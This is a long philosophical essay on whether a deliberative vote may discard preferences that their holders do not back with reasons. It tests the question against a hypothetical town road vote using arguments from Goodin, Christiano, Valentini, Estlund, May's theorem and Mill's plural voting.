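# Epistemic and procedural justifications for filtering preferences through deliberation

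## How deliberation filters preferences and why that needs a justification

Deliberative democracy is a family of theories about how a people should make its laws. Its supporters hold that citizens and officials who want to bind one another to a rule owe one another reasons for it, and that they should exchange those reasons publicly before the vote. In an early and influential statement of the ideal, quoted in Peter's *Deliberative Democracy*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen wrote that justification should proceed "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Gutmann and Thompson (2004), in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, trace the practice to fifth-century Athens and note that it long had an uneasy relation to democracy. Edmund Burke praised deliberation in defence of a parliament that resisted popular opinion, and John Stuart Mill wanted the better educated to lead the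 discussion. Writers such as John Dewey made wide public discussion a condition of democracy only in the early twentieth century.

Deliberation adds a step between the preferences people state and the preferences the vote finally counts. That step is a filter if it removes, changes or replaces some of those preferences. Some filters are mild, but others take away a vote that a person has already cast, and anyone who proposes one of those needs to justify it to the people who would lose their votes.

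### Counting preferences as given

The main rival to deliberation is aggregation, which combines people's preferences as they stand. Gutmann and Thompson describe two versions. In one, people vote, or elect representatives who vote, and the side with more votes wins. In the other, officials collect preferences and run them through a cost-benefit analysis. The second version already contains a filter, since the analysts may correct preferences that rest on false information. But an aggregative democrat will not discount a preference on the grounds that its holder cannot defend it.

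Gutmann and Thompson object that aggregation takes existing preferences as the baseline, along with whatever distribution of power shaped them, and offers no process through which people might change their views. They grant that it has advantages, since it yields a definite result without requiring a judgement about whether anyone's wishes are noble or base. They illustrate their objection with Oregon, which in the early 1990s ranked several hundred medical treatments for its publicly funded health care, mainly by cost and benefit. Capping a tooth ranked well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the state's commission held community meetings and revised the list, and most observers thought the new one was better. The legislators also found more money once they saw which treatments they would have to cut.

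A rule binds the people who voted against it. If they are told only that others want it, they learn just that they are outnumbered, but they can examine a reason for the rule, dispute it and perhaps come to accept it.

An aggregative democrat can reply that the method justifies the result, because everyone had one vote of equal weight and the loser can see that nobody cheated. This is a decent reply, so the demand for reasons needs its own argument. The demand is also narrower than it may seem. Gutmann and Thompson apply it to laws and decisions, and they accept that voters in an election express their will without giving reasons. Discarding ballots cast without reasons is therefore a separate proposal, and one can reject it while believing that every law needs a public justification.

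### A hundred residents choose a road

That proposal can matter a lot. For example, a town of 100 residents has to choose between two routes for a new road, North and South. Before the vote, the organisers ask each resident to give a reason for their choice, and some give none.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 55 | 45 |
| Residents who give no reason | 30 | 10 |
| Residents left if the organisers drop those preferences | 25 | 35 |

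North wins by 55 to 45 when all preferences count, but South wins by 35 to 25 when the 40 unreasoned ones are excluded. Nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new about either route.

A preference is unreasoned, in this sense, if its holder offers no reason that others could assess. It may still rest on knowledge. Someone who has walked the southern fields for forty years may rightly feel that they are a bad place for a road, but be unable to say why, or unwilling to say it in front of a room. Others among the 30 may simply like the sound of North. The count does not distinguish between these people. It also removes more than half of North's supporters but fewer than a quarter of South's.

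The organisers need a justification they can give to the 30, who will pay for the road and live beside it. The 30 were on the winning side until the organisers applied a rule about reasons. The ten silent supporters of South also have a complaint, but they at least got the road they wanted.

### Exclusion, revision and simulation

The organisers filtered by exclusion, which means dropping a preference. The other two ways of filtering would have treated the 30 differently.

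In revision, the holder of a preference hears the arguments and may change it. The town would hold its discussion, and then all 100 residents would vote. South could still win, 51 to 49, if six supporters of North switched and nobody moved in the other direction. But those six would have chosen to switch, and a resident who heard everything and stayed with North would still have a vote. When deliberative democrats say that discussion improves preferences, they mostly mean revision.

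Simulation replaces a preference with a model's estimate of what its holder would want under better conditions, for example after a week of good information and patient discussion. Welfare economists call a related idea preference purification. *The Econ within or the Econ above* links its rise to behavioural economics' challenge to the belief that people are rational. In the town, the organisers would keep the 60 reasoned preferences and use the model to estimate the other 40. South would then need only 16 of those 40 for a majority.

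Exclusion is harder to justify than simulation or revision, even though an error in simulation can shift the count more. Excluding one supporter of North narrows North's lead by one vote, while wrongly recording her as a supporter of South narrows it by two. But a defender of simulation can tell the resident that the estimate represents what she would want, and she can contest it on those terms. A defender of revision can point to her own final vote. A defender of exclusion cannot appeal to her will in either way, because the count includes nothing of hers, yet the decision binds her as it binds everyone else.

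### Goodin's laundered preferences

The idea that some preferences should not count is older than the demand for reasons, and it first arose from a worry about utilitarianism. Utilitarians judge laws and policies by how far they satisfy people's preferences or make people happy, and critics have long asked what follows when the preferences are vile. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) collects the standard cases. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that the mere presence of a small minority distresses it, in which case utilitarianism might favour removing the minority. Amartya Sen compared two societies that have identical levels of satisfaction, and so are equally good if only satisfaction counts, although in one a poor person gains from redistribution and in the other a sadist gains from torturing somebody.

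R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that such cases are far-fetched, since no actual persecutor wants anything intensely enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang finds this unconvincing. However weak each persecutor's desire is, the combined desires of a large enough majority will outweigh the suffering of a small enough minority in the utilitarian sum. He concludes that a liberal measure of social welfare should exclude the satisfaction of racist and malicious preferences.

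The political theorist Robert Goodin had already worked out a way to do this while keeping preferences as the basis of policy. In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in an earlier version in 1986, Goodin (1995) argues that one should try to clean up "dirty" preferences before discarding them or retreating to rights. Rights are output filters, which block certain decisions whatever people want, while input filters act earlier and keep certain preferences out of the calculation. Goodin thinks rights alone come too late, because a state that weighs a wish to humiliate someone disrespects that person even if it doesn't act on the wish.

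Goodin draws most of his grounds for an input filter from people's own preferences. People's choices can misrepresent what they want, for instance when they choose in ignorance. People may agree to give up their meddlesome wishes on condition that others do the same. They may also have preferences about their preferences, like someone who gives in to a desire he wishes he did not have. Some of these higher preferences may be only implicit. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt, for example, has plans for his life that depend on his health. Goodin's last ground comes from the act of adding up preferences. If officials try to satisfy preferences out of sympathy with people, then, as the economist John Harsanyi argued, that sympathy cannot oblige them to help a sadist.

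Goodin also observes that people do much of this laundering themselves. When they decide together, they tend to express their public-spirited preferences and hold back the selfish ones. He cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works quite differently from how they had said they would, and that community-oriented values became more important as the meetings went on. This is close to revision, as described above, though Goodin thinks people choose among preferences they already had rather than discover new ones.

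Little of this helps with the 30 residents. Wanting a road to go north is not a dirty preference. Nobody has shown that it conflicts with anything else the 30 want, and the residents never agreed to give up preferences they could not defend. If all 100 had agreed to that beforehand, the organisers would have a fairly good answer. Goodin also insists that laundering shuts no one out of the decision, because everybody's preferences count, though perhaps not all of them. But each resident has only one preference about the road, so discarding it would shut that resident out. Anyone who wants to exclude the 30 therefore has to argue that the lack of a reason is itself the defect, and Goodin does not supply that argument.

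### What a justification has to establish

The 30 could object in any of three ways. They might say that South is the wrong road, or that the town has no right to build it over their objection. Or they might accept that the town may build it but deny that they have any duty to comply.

The first complaint is about correctness, and it makes sense only if there is a procedure-independent standard. Such a standard measures whether a decision is right without referring to the procedure that actually produced it. For the road, the standard might be the number of deaths and the length of journeys for a given sum of money. If North would do better on that measure, South is the wrong choice however the residents chose it.

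The second complaint concerns legitimacy, or whether it is morally permissible to impose a decision on people, including those who disagree with it. The third concerns authority, a decision's power to create a duty to comply. Vasić, in *The Procedural Value of Epistemic Virtues*, reports the philosopher David Estlund's version of this distinction, in which legitimacy concerns coercion and authority concerns people's moral commitments. Whether the town may collect a levy for the road is a separate question from whether a resident who dodges it does wrong. Mladenović (2017), in *Epistemic Foundations of Democratic Authority*, argues that in practice a decision can be legitimate because people made it democratically and still create no obligation. His examples are decisions to suspend basic rights or to end democracy itself. Peter (2008), however, in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, defines legitimacy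 as the conditions under which a democratic decision has binding force, which brings it closer to authority.

None of the three guarantees the others. A town may permissibly build the worse road, and knowing the better route does not give an engineer the right to impose it. So evidence that a filter leads to better roads would answer the first complaint but not the other two.

The kind of procedure determines how much a result's standing depends on its correctness. Most writers start from a distinction that Rawls (1999) drew for justice in *A Theory of Justice*. Perfect procedural justice requires an independent criterion for the right result and a procedure sure to deliver it. In Rawls's example, several people want to share a cake equally. If the person who cuts it has to take the last piece, he will cut equal slices to get as much as he can. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an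 independent criterion but no procedure sure to satisfy it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but even a trial that follows every rule will sometimes convict an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent criterion. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each of them holds at the end is fair because it resulted from those bets.

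Peter extends the distinction from justice to legitimacy, and it can also be applied to the vote on the road. No known way of voting is sure to find the best route, so a perfect procedure is unavailable. If the vote resembles a trial, a filter resembles a rule of evidence. Courts keep some kinds of testimony from juries in the hope of better verdicts, and a rule against unreasoned preferences would need a similar justification, that it makes choosing the right road more likely. If the vote instead resembles a fair gamble, there is no right road to find, so better results cannot justify the filter. It would have to be part of what makes the vote fair. Rawls adds that a pure procedure must actually be carried out, which matters for simulation, because someone who would have won a bet is owed nothing if the bet was never made.

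The two kinds of defence match a division among deliberative democrats. Some value deliberation only as a means to good decisions, while others see value in justifying laws to the people who must obey them. Gutmann and Thompson think an adequate theory needs both, and that the two usually support each other. The two defences are still worth separating in the case of the 30 residents, because they lead to different answers.

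On the first answer, the town set their preferences aside because a vote limited to preferences backed by reasons is more likely to choose the better road. On the second, it did so because people who impose a road on their neighbours owe them a reason for it, and a rule requiring a reason from all 100 residents treats them as equals.

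## Equal standing as the justification

The claim that demanding reasons treats people as equals depends on their equal standing, which means that no one's judgement or interests count for less than anyone else's.

*The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 1997) describes and criticizes the two simplest views that base legitimacy on equal treatment. Fair proceduralism holds that democratic decisions are legitimate because they result from majority rule, which is a fair procedure. Fair deliberative proceduralism adds that citizens should have an equal, or at least fair, chance to contribute arguments to the discussion before they vote. Neither view includes a claim about the quality of the results. Estlund doubts that any theorist has defended fair proceduralism in its pure form, so the case for equality is better taken from philosophers who believe in it.

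### Why people should have an equal say

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, holds that law and policy should advance everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what that requires, so the residents of a town could not agree from its decisions alone on whether it had treated them as equals. He therefore looks for an equality that everyone can see, which he calls public equality. He thinks a society achieves it by guaranteeing liberal rights and an economic minimum, and by giving each person an equal say where they disagree about the law. He also thinks people have a fundamental interest in having their judgements about justice and the common good respected when others disagree with them. Brettschneider, in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, lists two further interests that support Christiano's principle: feeling at home in one's society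 and having an equal moral standing in it.

A demand for reasons fits this view well, because the losers can more easily see that they were taken into account if the decision's supporters have explained it and listened to their objections.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron bases his defence of majority voting on respect for people's judgement. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that people who think hard and in good faith about rights still reach different conclusions. A majority vote respects them because it gives each person's view the most weight it can have if all views are to count equally. If a view deserves this respect because someone reached it by thinking, others should presumably hear her reasoning as well as count her vote. But Waldron does not make the respect depend on whether she persuades them.

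Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None* (2014), starts from the worry that a person who has to live under decisions that someone else has more power to make is that person's social inferior, even if the decisions are good. An equal opportunity to influence the decisions prevents this. Reasons matter too, since someone who can demand an explanation is in a better position than someone who can only take orders. But a servant remains a servant even if his master explains his orders, so on Kolodny's view the equal opportunity has to come first.

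Valentini (2013), in *Justice, Disagreement and Democracy*, links equality and reasons most directly. She argues that social arrangements should be justifiable to the people who live under them as free and equal rational agents. When people reasonably disagree about which arrangements meet that test, they respect one another by exchanging reasons and then voting. She limits the argument to what she calls thick disagreement, in which people also disagree about what would make a claim about justice true. In thin disagreement, they share a standard and differ only about what satisfies it. Valentini compares thin disagreement to friends splitting a restaurant bill who get different totals. If one is known to be outstanding at arithmetic, the others should let him settle it.

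The dispute about the road could be either kind. If all 100 residents want the fewest deaths and the shortest journeys for the money, their disagreement is thin, and on Valentini's account they have no principled reason to vote instead of asking a good traffic engineer. If some care more about the southern fields than journey times, nobody has the expertise to settle the matter for the rest.

### A reason for each road or a reason from each resident

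All four philosophers can support the claim that everyone should have an equal chance to offer reasons. Writers on deliberation often conflate this with the much stronger claim that the town's organisers need, which is that only the people who offer reasons should count.

They could try to derive it from reciprocity. The 30 silent supporters of North were ready to impose a road on their neighbours without telling them why. Residents who spoke up exposed their views to criticism and risked looking foolish, while the 30 risked neither and kept the same power over the result. On this argument, a person who will not answer to her neighbours has already stopped treating them as equals, so she cannot complain if they don't count her vote.

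This argument has some merit, but South's supporters have heard reasons for North from 25 of its supporters, and they can assess those reasons and reply to them. Excluding the other 30 gives South's supporters no further reasons to examine. If nobody could give a reason for North, its opponents would have a strong case against building it, but that would only support requiring that someone give a reason for each road, not that every resident give one.

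The organisers might answer that the 25 speakers won only because the 30 voted with them, perhaps from quite different motives, which the losers never got to challenge. That loss is a reason to ask the 30 what they think, perhaps more than once, but not to cancel their votes. People can fail in a duty to their fellow citizens and still keep their share in the decision. For example, a voter who never reads about the candidates still gets a ballot.

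Christiano describes a similar case, in which a legislature forbids one citizen, who has done no wrong, to vote in an election or two. The loss is small, but Christiano thinks even small violations of public equality can justify overturning a democratic decision if they are clear enough, because an assembly gets its authority from realising public equality and loses that authority when it clearly violates public equality. The 30 lose their vote on only one road, but they too lose it publicly. Whether they have "done no wrong" depends on whether silence is a wrong, and the organisers would have to prove that it is.

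They could also say that they are not slighting anybody's interests. Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, raises this difficulty about extra votes for the educated, which Mill recommended and Britain had for some years. Such a scheme need not imply that educated people's interests matter more, since its supporters might just believe that educated people are better at judging what would serve everyone's interests equally. Estlund rejects the scheme on other grounds, but he thinks Christiano has no obvious way to rule it out.

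The organisers could defend their own rule in the same way, by saying that the interests of the 30 matter as much as anyone's and that people who can explain themselves are better judges of those interests. But Christiano holds that people also have a separate interest in having their judgement respected. The rule sets back that interest by giving a resident's judgement no weight because she did not defend it, however much the organisers care about how the road will affect her. The 30 would have a much weaker complaint under a theory of equal standing that left this interest out.

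### Estlund's coin

Estlund thinks the fairness of voting cannot give democratic decisions most of their legitimacy. He argued in 1997 that flipping a coin is the fairest way to choose between two options when people disagree. But people would have no strong moral reason to obey laws chosen this way, and the government would have no strong warrant to enforce them.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) imagines a country that chooses its candidates and issues as it does now but replaces each vote with a random draw. This would save a great deal of money and effort, and everyone's chance of changing the outcome would be equal because it would be zero.

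Adding discussion does not obviously explain why voting would be better than a random choice. Estlund's 1997 paper describes a "Post-Deliberative Coin Flip", in which citizens discuss the options fully and the state then chooses at random among those that still have some support. Each remaining option has the same chance, however many people back it. In one respect this looks fairer than voting, since no view is disadvantaged by being unpopular. Estlund argues that fair deliberative proceduralism gives no reason to prefer either method, but that most people do have a preference. He suggests that this is because they expect their fellow citizens' views to be somewhat intelligent, or at least more so than a coin flip.

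This rests on an account of what procedural fairness is for. If people agree on the best policy, they can simply adopt it. If they do not know the best policy but agree on who would find it, they can put that person in charge. If they cannot agree on that either, they may still agree to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and hold a vote. If they dispute even that, they can only choose at random. Estlund describes this as a retreat from substance, and he thinks people often do better not to retreat. For example, a father who gives cinema money to his own child and none to the neighbour's has not used a fair procedure, but it would be odd to call him unfair.

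In the road example, a coin toss would give North and South a 50 per cent chance each, because both have supporters after the discussion. If the organisers then excluded the 30, North would still have 25 supporters and the same 50 per cent chance, so on this conception of fairness the 30 would have lost nothing. That is hard to believe when their votes have been discarded, and it suggests that fairness in voting involves more than equal chances.

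### Equal influence and May's theorem

Many defenders of voting reply that fairness requires equal influence, and that a coin gives nobody any influence. A theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 helps to state the difference. For a choice between two options, he showed, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Decisiveness: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes.
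- Anonymity: the result stays the same if any two voters exchange votes.
- Neutrality: the result reverses if every voter switches sides, so neither option has an advantage.
- Positive responsiveness: if the options are tied or North is ahead, and one voter moves towards North while nobody else changes, North wins.

Deciding by coin toss amounts to declaring a tie regardless of the votes and then breaking it at random. This satisfies decisiveness, anonymity and neutrality. It fails positive responsiveness, because the result stays a tie however many voters change their minds.

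Voting tends to select what most people think best and a coin flip does not, a difference that has nothing to do with finding the right answer. But May's proof that only majority rule meets four conditions doesn't show that all four are part of fairness. May associated anonymity with equality, and a coin flip satisfies anonymity. Estlund can say that positive responsiveness is valuable, but not as part of fairness. He says something similar in his 2009 reply to Christiano, where he holds that a procedure that tracks preferences serves a standard for outcomes, namely that they should reflect what people want.

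The strength of this answer depends on why responsiveness matters. If it matters because people are better off when they get what they want, Estlund is right that it is a standard for outcomes, though a much more modest one than justice. But suppose the town clerk knows everybody's preferences perfectly and announces North without holding a vote. Many residents would object that nobody had asked them, even though a vote would have produced the same outcome. If their objection is sound, part of the value of responsiveness lies in people making the decision themselves, and that part looks like equal standing.

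Equal influence does not by itself imply majority rule, either. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, proposes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and the town would draw one ballot at random to decide the matter. With all 100 ballots included, North would have a 55 per cent chance of winning. If the organisers threw out the 40 unreasoned ballots, its chance would fall to 25 in 60, or about 42 per cent. Excluded voters would therefore lose influence under lottery voting, even though it does not count a majority, whereas excluding them would not change the odds of Estlund's coin flip.

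*Rights, Minipublics, and Judicial Review* uses chance at an earlier stage, to select the voters. Waldron prefers legislatures to courts when people disagree about rights, but the paper argues that his premises actually support drawing ordinary citizens by lot to deliberate and vote on which reasonable interpretation of a basic right becomes law. Most people would have no vote, but their exclusion would imply nothing about their judgement, and the draw would not favour either side. If the town drew 60 of its 100 residents at random, it could expect about 33 supporters of North and 27 of South. The organisers' 60 voters instead split 25 for North and 35 for South.

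### Replies from Christiano and Valentini

Estlund's exchange with Christiano concerns the problem of levelling down. A principle that requires only equal shares is satisfied if everyone has nothing, so deciding by coin flip would satisfy it, because everyone would equally have no influence. Christiano answers, as Estlund reports it, that it makes no sense to want something distributed equally unless more of it is better. A principle of equality must therefore require equality at the highest possible level.

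Estlund offers a counterexample in which three friends are choosing a film and none of them much minds which they see. They would be happy to pick at random, but if they vote, each may insist on an equal vote. They can therefore want equal influence without wanting more of it. This seems right as a point of logic, but it does little to weaken Christiano's view, since he can hold both principles. Estlund accepts that Christiano's whole view avoids the levelling-down objection, because it also values having more influence. The residents who will live beside the new road also differ from the friends, because they care about the outcome.

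Christiano also proposed that a fair procedure takes people's relevant features into account, whereas Estlund's coin ignores all their features. Estlund replies that this is substantive fairness, or giving people their due, and that anyone who recommends democracy on this ground recommends it for its results. That does not follow, because what a resident is due may include a say in the decision, and the town can deny her that whichever road it builds.

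Valentini's *Justice and Democracy*, an earlier version of her argument, objects to deciding by coin toss, with or without prior discussion. She imagines telling a Catholic and an atheist that a coin toss will settle whether abortion should be legal. Both could reasonably object that nobody has heard their reasons. A lottery held after discussion would meet that objection, so she adds a second one. When a majority passes a law, the minority can hold its members to account as the law's authors, but a law chosen by lottery has no author.

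Her point about accountability is good, but it has limits. Citizens who vote to settle a question by lottery are responsible for that choice, and the minority can ask them to defend it. Valentini also allows that lotteries might be justified where majority rule shuts out a permanent minority. Still, the demand for reasons fits naturally into the equal-standing view through accountability, because the losers know who made the decision and can ask them why. They can ask the 30 as well, but only because the 30 helped to make the decision by having their votes counted.

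These replies weaken Estlund's argument considerably. He argues that fair procedures confer little legitimacy because flipping a coin confers little. But if a coin flip lacks the feature that makes voting fair, we can't infer from it how much legitimacy voting confers. Estlund's objection defeats only a theory that rests on equal chances alone, and he says himself that it is not clear anyone has held one. Theories that rest on equal influence, or on respect for people's judgement, can explain why a town should vote rather than flip a coin.

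Equal standing does not easily explain why people should talk before they vote. Estlund considers the suggestion that discussion makes people's convictions more truly their own, and finds that it only refines the idea of a fair vote. Valentini has a better answer, that people show respect by listening to one another whether or not anyone changes their mind. This means residents owe it to each other to listen, but it doesn't justify discarding the votes of people who had nothing to say. To justify that as a matter of equality, the organisers would need a version of the reciprocity argument in which silence is a choice anyone could have avoided.

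### Who finds it easy to give reasons

The organisers can present their rule as equal treatment because its terms are the same for everybody. A vote counts if the voter gives a reason, just as a ballot counts if it is clearly marked. May's condition of anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same when voters exchange votes, shows what this defence depends on. Suppose six silent supporters of North exchange votes with six residents who gave reasons for South, and the same residents speak as before, with those six now arguing for North. The town still prefers North by 55 to 45, but the filtered count changes from 35–25 for South to 31–29 for North.

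If a ballot consists only of a choice of road, the filter breaks anonymity, because the result depends on which residents hold which preference. The organisers can reply that the reason is also part of the ballot, and that the result would have been the same if residents had swapped complete ballots. That reply is convincing only if every resident could give a reason about as easily as any other.

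The political scientist Lynn Sanders, in *Against Deliberation* (1997), and the political theorist Iris Marion Young, in *Communication and the Other* (1996), object that a demand for reasons favours people whose education and social position have trained them to argue. The approved way of speaking in a meeting is usually calm, orderly and general. It moves from premises to conclusions and appeals to the common good. People who speak with anger, or hesitantly, or mainly about their own lives may find that others do not treat what they say as an argument, even when they are free to attend and speak for as long as anyone else. Measurements of who speaks and who persuades can help show how large this inequality is, but the objection is to the standard itself. Equal speaking time would not meet that objection if listeners recognised only one style of speech as reasoning.

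The objection is more serious for exclusion than for revision, because under revision a resident who argues badly keeps her vote. Under the organisers' rule, she loses her influence in the discussion and then her vote, for the same reason. If the town also applies the rule to decisions about the school and the library, it will exclude much the same people each time. They could become a permanent minority of the kind that worries Valentini, even on questions where most residents agree with them.

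Defenders of deliberation can reply by broadening what counts as a reason. Sanders proposes testimony, in which people describe their own experience in their own way, and Young adds greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. Young does not want to abolish argument, and many deliberative democrats have accepted something like her list. The resident who has walked the southern fields for forty years may have no theory of drainage, but she can describe the winter when water covered the lane for a month and the milk lorry could not get through. Her neighbours can ask which winter it was, check her account against their own memories, and consult an engineer. Because she has offered a consideration that others can assess, her preference is now a reasoned one by any sensible definition.

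This answers much of the objection to deliberation, but it makes the organisers' rule harder to apply, because somebody has to decide which stories contain a reason. If the organisers accepted stories from 11 of the 30 silent supporters of North and from nobody else, North would win by 36 to 35, so their rulings could decide where the road goes. A strict standard would bring back the bias that Sanders and Young describe, while a very loose one that counted "I have always liked the north side" as a reason would exclude almost nobody.

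Some residents would also fail the loosest test for reasons that don't reflect badly on them. A man who needs frequent hospital treatment may prefer North because it shortens the drive, but may not want the whole town to know he is ill. He has a good reason and could state it. If the organisers drop his vote because he keeps his reason to himself, he must give up more privacy than his healthy neighbours to be counted. They could let him explain himself privately to an official, but then the rest of the town could not assess or answer what he said.

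## Estlund's case for fair procedures that tend toward right decisions

If the organisers cannot defend their rule as equal treatment, they can argue instead that it leads to better decisions. In his theory of epistemic proceduralism, Estlund tries to make the quality of decisions count towards their legitimacy without handing power to the people who know best. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) He does not discuss rules like the organisers', but his theory has fairly clear implications for them.

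### From right decisions to reliable procedures

Estlund starts from the claim that some political decisions are better than others, whatever anyone thinks of them. He intends this as a minimal claim. Anyone who believes that sex discrimination is unjust already accepts one political truth, and it is then hard to deny that some people know more such truths than others.

The simplest theory of this kind is a correctness theory, in which a decision is legitimate only if it is right. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the longer version of his 1997 paper, Estlund finds one in Rousseau. Rousseau thought that a properly conducted vote discovers the general will, which is what all the citizens' wills have in common, and that nobody may impose anything else on them. Estlund reads Joshua Cohen in a similar way, because Cohen counts a decision as legitimate if free and equal citizens would agree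 to it in an ideal discussion. A real vote can reach a different decision, so the ideal discussion provides a procedure-independent standard for judging it.

Under a correctness theory, if North wins but South was the better route, the town has no right to build North. The 45 who voted for South will presumably think it has no right. Estlund is bothered that many such objectors are conscientious. The number of objectors alone would not bother him, since some people reject laws for bad reasons, like a man who insists on being king. A correctness theory also makes every mistaken law illegitimate, and even a good democracy will pass many of them.

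Estlund therefore ties legitimacy to a procedure's tendency to reach right decisions. In his 1997 formula, a legitimate procedure has to be fair, and its defenders must be able to show, in terms acceptable to all reasonable citizens, that it is epistemically the best of the procedures that are better than random. In the 2008 formula, democracy is better than random and epistemically the best of the generally acceptable procedures. He writes in the preface to *Democratic Authority* that the book supersedes his papers where they differ.

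Estlund's later formula drops fairness as a separate condition, but Cerovac (2021), in *Re-Reading Estlund*, thinks little has changed. In the earlier papers, Estlund first removes the unfair procedures and then picks the most accurate of the rest. In the later book, he asks which procedure all qualified citizens would accept. They would like the most accurate one but cannot agree on who deserves more influence, so they settle for equal influence and look for the most accurate procedure within that limit.

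Under the 1997 formula, the 30 could complain that the filter is unfair, however accurate it is, but under the later one they have to show that it is unacceptable from some qualified point of view. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) says that political equality is "not some natural right" and expects some inequalities to be acceptable.

### Deference, demandingness and invidious comparisons

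Estlund sets three tests for any theory that ties legitimacy to good decisions and argues that his own does better on them than a correctness theory does.

One problem is deference. Rousseau told the losing voter to conclude that she had been wrong about the general will. Estlund thinks she need not, and he supports this by imagining a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it. Someone who knows that 999 of the statements are true cuts the deck and reads that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund suggests that she could grant that the statement is almost certainly true and still decline to adopt that judgement as her own. This is a strange state of mind, and many people would say that such odds are reason enough to adopt it. But Estlund needs only the weaker claim that a reasonable citizen might refuse to defer. In his own theory, the losing voter must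 comply with the decision but may still think it wrong.

The problem of demandingness concerns how accurate voters have to be. Suppose the town's votes pick the better option six times out of ten. Under a correctness theory, four of those ten decisions are illegitimate, and its defenders can avoid this result only by claiming that voters are much more accurate. Under epistemic proceduralism, all ten can be legitimate, within limits, if no acceptable procedure does better. Estlund does not base even this modest accuracy on Condorcet's jury theorem, a mathematical result about majorities, because he doubts that its assumptions hold in politics.

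The problem of invidious comparisons matters most for the organisers. People who disagree about who is wise will also disagree about what qualifies someone as wise, so a public defence of voting cannot depend on sorting citizens by competence. Estlund appeals to the circumstances of the vote instead, and gives seven conditions as examples:

- Every adult may take part.
- Participants sincerely address questions of justice, and not the advantage of their group.
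- They share a conception of justice.
- They judge arguments fairly, whoever offers them and however many people agree.
- Each person's views are easily available to the others, at least through someone else who holds them.
- Participants have varied personal, educational and cultural experience.
- They are healthy, safe and literate enough to spend some time on politics.

A town whose residents each vote for the road that suits them would fail the second of these conditions, and Estlund does not claim to have shown that the conditions are enough. So his theory passes the test only provisionally. If discussion under good conditions did no better than chance, a democratic vote would not have the legitimacy he wants to explain.

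### Why a wrong verdict still binds

Estlund uses the jury trial as his model of a procedure whose mistakes are binding. When a jury acquits a defendant, nobody may punish him privately. When it convicts him, the jailer must not release him, even if the jailer correctly believes he is innocent. This is partly because evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation make trials tend to convict only the guilty. If courts chose their verdicts at random, it is hard to see why a jailer should respect them. Estlund thinks the same holds for laws. A citizen whose taxes are unjustly high still has to pay them if a properly working democracy passed the law after airing his objections, provided the taxes leave him enough for a decent life.

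The philosopher William Rehg objected that a procedure's good record is no consolation to a voter who thinks it has failed this time. Estlund replied that a patient who has joined a medical study and promised to take any treatment with a 60 per cent cure rate ought to take the treatment even if she knows it will not cure her. But most citizens, unlike the patient, have never promised to obey the state.

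His later work tries to fill this gap with what he calls normative consent. Estlund argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, refusing does not remove the obligation to obey it. People without criminal courts would be wrong to reject something like trial by jury, partly because it can be recognised from all qualified points of view as reasonably accurate. It is far less clear that the 30 would be wrong to reject the organisers' filter, since they could sensibly say that they would accept the result of an ordinary vote.

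Courts remove jurors who are friends or enemies of the accused because both sides can recognise that specific tie as a source of bias. The organisers might also appeal to this part of the jury analogy, but courts do not discount a juror's vote because she said little in the jury room, and juries in the English tradition usually give no reasons for their verdicts.

### Whose objections count

Estlund argues that even if some people know better, their knowledge does not give them a right to rule. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor is allowed to operate on a patient mainly because the patient consents, but Estlund points out that most people never consented to their government.

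Estlund replaces consent with the qualified acceptability requirement. A justification for political power must be acceptable from every point of view except those that some defect disqualifies. His examples of people with disqualified views are those who are crazy or vicious, and those who think their race has a right to rule others. A point of view can be qualified without being true. Even if the pope knows God's will, Estlund says, it does not follow that the state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

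One objection is that whoever decides which points of view are qualified can silence opponents by calling them unreasonable. Estlund replies that if no point of view is disqualified, Nazis can veto every justification. He also holds that who is qualified is a moral question with a right answer, which no official can change by decree. In an earlier paper, *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (1998), he noted that any sect could define "reasonable" to cover only its own members, and concluded that a theory like his must include the claim that its own definition is the true one.

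This answers the charge that the requirement is arbitrary, but in practice fallible people will still decide whose objections count. The organisers could claim that anyone who wants her preference to count without giving a reason is unreasonable, so her objection to the filter carries no weight, but that would assume what they have to prove. The requirement also applies to objections to a justification and does not directly affect voting. A racist still has a vote, even though his complaint about equal votes cannot defeat the case for them.

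### Mill's extra votes for the educated

The requirement excludes rule by a few sages fairly easily, because nobody could identify the sages to everyone's satisfaction. Mill's proposal is harder to reject. He wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and the better educated to have several, perhaps five or six for a lawyer or a physician. *Rejecting Mill on Plural Votes* (2013) stresses that Mill expected everyone to benefit, including people with only one vote, and did not think the scheme insulted them. He distinguished "entire exclusion from a voice in the common concerns" from giving others a greater voice.

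By that measure the organisers' filter is harsher than Mill's scheme. If they had instead counted each reasoned preference twice and each unreasoned one once, North and South would have tied at 80 votes each. The 30 would have lost some, but not all, of their influence.

Estlund discusses Mill's idea in a chapter of his book titled "Why Not an Epistocracy of the Educated?" An epistocracy is rule by those who know better, or a voting system that gives them more say. Estlund grants that a good education probably improves political judgement. His demographic objection is that educated people may also share features that damage their judgement enough to cancel the benefit. For example, they may come disproportionately from certain classes or races, and this may bias their views on public questions. A defender of plural voting could adjust the weights of votes to correct for known differences,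 but not for biases that nobody has yet identified. The objection holds if a qualified person could reasonably suspect such biases, even if nobody has proved that they exist.

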